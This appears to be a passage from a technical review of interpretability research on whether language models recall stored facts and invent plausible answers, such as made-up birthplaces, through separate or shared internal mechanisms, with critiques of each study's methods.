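The researchers describe these latents as driving the errors, but their method of choosing them would also select a latent that simply means "1993" if that year was often the wrong answer. Changing the latents while the model writes would better test whether they drive the errors, and the researchers propose this as a next step. The name errors in their examples replace one famous person with another. A signal for unfamiliar names would miss these mistakes, and other probes can also miss errors driven by strong associations.

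## Are generalization and recall carried out by separate parts of a model?

When a model makes up a birthplace for Wilson Brown, it might use components that play no part in recalling where LeBron James was born. If so, researchers could detect made-up answers by checking which components were active. But if the same components produce both answers, the two processes may differ only in degree, and some made-up answers may look just like recalled ones.

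Three arrangements seem possible. A model might have separate machinery for recalling and for inventing, and use one or the other depending on the name. It might have a single process that retrieves whatever the model has stored about a name and uses it to complete the sentence, producing an invention when it retrieves very little. Or two processes might run in parallel for every name, one supplying stored facts and the other supplying whatever usually fits the sentence, and the stronger one determines the answer.

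| | Recall components while the model invents an answer | Effect of disabling those components |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machinery | Idle | Answers about known entities fail, but inventions stay the same |
| One process | Active, but retrieving little | Both kinds of answer change |
| Competing routes | Active, but too weak to win | The model starts inventing answers about known entities |

If a pattern-based route competes with a recall route, weakening the pattern-based one should let the model recall some correct answers that were previously suppressed. The default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku involves a similar competition, but between answering and abstaining. In word formation, strict separation is hard to reconcile with evidence that GPT-J forms new nouns by analogy with stored ones, because generalizing would then depend on memory.

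### The standard account of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found that the process has three steps.

Early feed-forward layers first add information about the subject, "Beats Music", to the hidden state at its last subword token. The researchers used this hidden state to rank the vocabulary and checked how many of the top 50 items appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. In the later layers, nearly half did. For the average of the subject's subword tokens before the first layer, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Attention then carries information about the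 relation, "is owned by", to the end of the sentence, where attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. The researchers observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

One experiment tested when information moves to the final position by blocking its attention to certain words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

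The enriched hidden state contains associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top items included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If a later step picks the wrong association, the model will produce a wrong answer by the same process that produces right ones.

According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers are important for storing facts in GPT-style models, but Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their account does not cover what happens when a model makes something up.

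### Errors that follow the same path

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, extended the analysis to wrong answers. They suspected that some errors come from real associations. For example, a model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often occur together. (They give "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct answer based on the same association, but that is wrong too. He taught there.)

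Researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 questions about real people, each asking for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended on what the model associates with that person. They called the other errors unassociated.

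| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up about 16% of Llama's errors and mostly concerned well-known people. The researchers divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

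Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The hidden states at the person's name had about the same norm, and attention carried about as much information from the name to the end of the sentence. For unassociated errors, the hidden states at the name had norms about 5% smaller in the middle layers, and attention carried less information. The hidden states at the end of the sentence were also more similar across people, presumably because they contained little beyond the wording of the question.

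Detectors therefore worked much better on unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last subword token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
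| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For associated errors, the model's confidence and the person's popularity were almost useless, while hidden states did somewhat better. Llama's best score was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so its hidden states contain a little information about whether such an answer is right.

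The researchers also tried to train Llama to abstain. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers it was meant to preserve, Llama abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors. But it abstained on only 28% of associated errors, about the same rate as on questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it abstained on only 33% of new associated errors.

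These results are good evidence that associated errors don't come from separate machinery. Unassociated errors are harder to interpret. Cheang and colleagues attribute them to a different internal process, but they measured differences of degree, such as shorter hidden states and weaker attention, which a single process would also produce if it found little to retrieve. The two classes of error also come from a cut-off on a continuous scale, so they would exist even if there were only one process.

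### Is the sorting circular?

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by whether blocking attention to the name mattered, so their finding that this attention matters more for associated errors is unsurprising. They acknowledge this and offer two other interventions as independent confirmation. Corrupting the hidden states at the name, or at the end of the sentence, also strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors, and affected unassociated errors less.

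The test at the name is not very independent of the sorting. Information about the name can reach the end of the sentence only through attention, so if blocking attention barely changes the output, corrupting the name shouldn't change it much either. This objection applies less to the test at the end of the sentence. Page views are even better evidence, because they come from outside the model and the sorting doesn't force associated errors to be about popular people. The abstention training is also a useful check, because it measures how the model behaves on new questions.

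The cut-off is another weakness. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and some unassociated errors may depend on the name as much as those answers do. The same cut-off applies to dates and to names of relatives, although blocking attention may affect the two differently.

An answer can also depend on a person's name without depending on stored facts about the person. A model could guess that a man called Kowalski had a father called Jan because the surname is Polish. This would be productive generalization, yet blocking attention to "Kowalski" would change the output. But such guesses should be most common for obscure people, and only 1% of answers about the least popular group were associated errors. So guesses based on the name seem to pass the cut-off only rarely.

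### Mount Cook and Mount Silverhorn

Tuomi found in *Contrastive Projection* that real names in Phi-2 promote related facts, while invented names promote only fragments of the names themselves. The model's answers about invented people can still be as specific as its answers about real ones. It credited Nikola Tesla with the "Tesla coil" and the invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche with the "first practical electric motor".

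In another set of prompts, the model had to give the height of a mountain. The prompts described both Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next subword tokens, and lower entropy means more confidence.

| Mountain | Entropy | Height given | Items promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
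| Mount Everest | 1.23 | 29,032 feet | "Nepal", "Tibet", "Himalaya" |
| Mount Cook | 2.14 | 3,724 metres | "volcano", "climbers", "Peaks" |
| Mount Silverhorn | 2.36 | About 2,800 metres | "1100", "1200", "1300" |

Phi-2 was almost as confident about Silverhorn as about Cook, although only Cook's height was correct. Entropy separated real inventors from invented ones more clearly, ranging from 1.5 to 2.5 for real inventors and from 3.4 to 6.3 for invented ones. The mountain prompts probably narrow down the answer, because the tallest peak in a major range is likely to be a few thousand metres high whatever its name. A model can therefore be confident without having stored anything about the particular mountain.

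This result would be expected from a single process that relies on the rest of the sentence when nothing is stored about Silverhorn. But competing routes could also explain it, if Cook's stored height outweighs the usual range of heights. Tuomi's method subtracts one mountain's hidden state from the other's, which removes whatever the two have in common, so it could easily miss a pattern-based route that was equally active for both.

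Ludvig von Vogelkirche's name has seven more subword tokens than Tesla's, so part of the difference between their hidden states could come from position in the text. However, the promoted words followed the same pattern when the names had equal length. The hidden states also differed more between real and invented entities (0.98 relative to their size) than between two real ones (0.70), but Tuomi treats this as only suggestive because name length could have affected it.

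The examples were also chosen as the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and an item missing from the top of the list may still be weakly present. The promoted words are not always factually correct either, since Mount Cook is not a volcano.

### Removing what only a few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) try to separate memorization from general computation in a model's weights. They start from the curvature of the training loss, which is high in a direction if the loss rises steeply when the weights move slightly that way.

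A memorised passage typically depends on a few directions with high curvature, but each passage depends on different ones. Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single text and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the shared direction has a curvature of 1 and the other only 0.1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and leave shared computation mostly intact.

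The researchers did this in three feed-forward layers of a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit clearly separates reciting a text from reasoning about one, but it does not separate factual recall from productive generalization. The model kept at least 74% of its factual accuracy after losing nearly all its ability to recite. The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, even though adding two numbers is a standard example of applying a general method. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

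The method seems to separate weights that many texts use from weights that few texts use. Consistent with this, accuracy in naming companies' chief executives, a rarer kind of fact, fell by 78%, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities barely changed. Merullo and colleagues add that the weights it affects might perform precise calculations rather than store memories. The method may not need curvature, because a simpler one that removes the smallest components of the weight matrices reduced recitation about as much.

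The test closest to word formation uses Boar Etruscan, an invented language similar to pig Latin. The prompt gives the model the language's rules, so the test doesn't show whether the edit affects patterns learned in training, such as adding "-ness" to form nouns.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found that how well generalization and recall separate depends on the layer and on the data used to measure curvature. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. Keeping about 45 high-curvature directions in the first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but cut its accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated the two. In a second classifier, trained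 with some wrong labels, a late layer showed a clear separation when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labelled images, but a weaker one when they included the wrong labels.

They also trained a small transformer to infer the relationship between pairs of numbers from examples in its prompt. It first learned to handle new relationships, then got worse at them as it memorized the ones in its training data. Removing low-curvature directions from one feed-forward layer made it worse on the memorized relationships but recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new ones. This is what we would expect if the two routes compete and the memorized solution overrides a general one that is still partly there. The same edit in an attention layer only made performance worse. This case differs from that of names, however, because memorization interfered with generalization here,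 whereas a model that invents a birthplace has the opposite problem.

### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a separation between reasoning and memory in hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?", and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory, such as one about the capital of the USA. GPT-4o sorted the questions in one large collection by scoring each from 0 to 1, and the researchers gave every question in each of the other collections the same label.

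The resulting direction separated the two groups in four model families. Positions along it also varied by degree, correlating with GPT-4o's scores at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the middle. This gradual spread does not suggest that the models switch between two separate systems.

After tuning the steering strength on separate examples, the researchers steered the models along the direction, towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions. This raised Gemma 2 9B's score on one set of reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%. On PopQA, a collection of factual questions about entities, the four models gained only 0.8 to 2.2 points.

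The direction seems to show what kind of answer a question calls for, not whether the model has stored that answer. "Where was Wilson Brown born?" and "Where was LeBron James born?" are both memory questions, so both would presumably fall on the memory side. Hong and colleagues also use "memorization" to mean doing badly on altered versions of familiar problems, which is different from factual recall.

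*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports that a single direction in the small model Qwen3-0.6B perfectly separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones, with an AUROC of 1.00. But a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 0.991, so the direction may reflect vocabulary. In an earlier comparison of two question collections that were not matched for length, question length alone reached 0.994. After further training on mathematics, the model still separated the two groups perfectly, but the separating direction had turned by about 63 degrees on average, so no fixed direction in the model represents the difference.

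### Two routes for copying

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* provides the clearest evidence for parallel routes. It tests attention heads that copy tokens and attention heads that copy meanings by replacing their outputs with average values while a model copies or translates lists of words.

In Llama 2 7B, disabling the token-copying heads ruined the copying of random tokens but not translation. Disabling the meaning-copying heads damaged translation but left the copying of random tokens intact. The model could still copy English words after either intervention, because either set of heads can copy them alone. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it began to paraphrase sentences it was asked to repeat, for example changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but less clear in Pythia.

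The researchers draw a comparison with psychologists' accounts of reading, in which one route turns letters into sounds and another goes straight from the whole word to its meaning. Brain damage can leave someone with only the second route, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

In this experiment, disabling one route makes the other take over, as the competing-routes picture predicts. But both routes copy from the prompt, and neither retrieves facts from training. The result shows that transformers can develop parallel routes for one task, which makes parallel routes for facts more plausible but isn't evidence that they exist.

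### Rules and exceptions in one network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) draws a distinction much closer to the one between productive generalization and factual recall. A language model has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also memorize "went" and the capital of France. The paper assumes a network needs to do both at once, in contrast to the older view that memorization gets in the way of generalization. It is a theory of neural networks, though, and does not locate either ability in a particular language model.

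*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) tries to divide a network trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. It ranks the neurons by importance, then assigns the high-scoring ones to generalization and the low-scoring ones to memorizing the wrong answers. Any ranking can be split in two, so the division is meaningful only if each group can perform its own function without the other. Memorizing a wrong sum is also only a rough proxy for learning a fact about a person, which may appear in many different sentences.

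Evidence from training also suggests that the two abilities are hard to separate. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that memorization and generalization emerge at roughly the same time early in the training of Pythia models, and seem to depend on each other. It also notes that other researchers have questioned whether current methods for locating memories find the right parameters. If these methods don't, their failure to find separate parts would be weak evidence that none exist.
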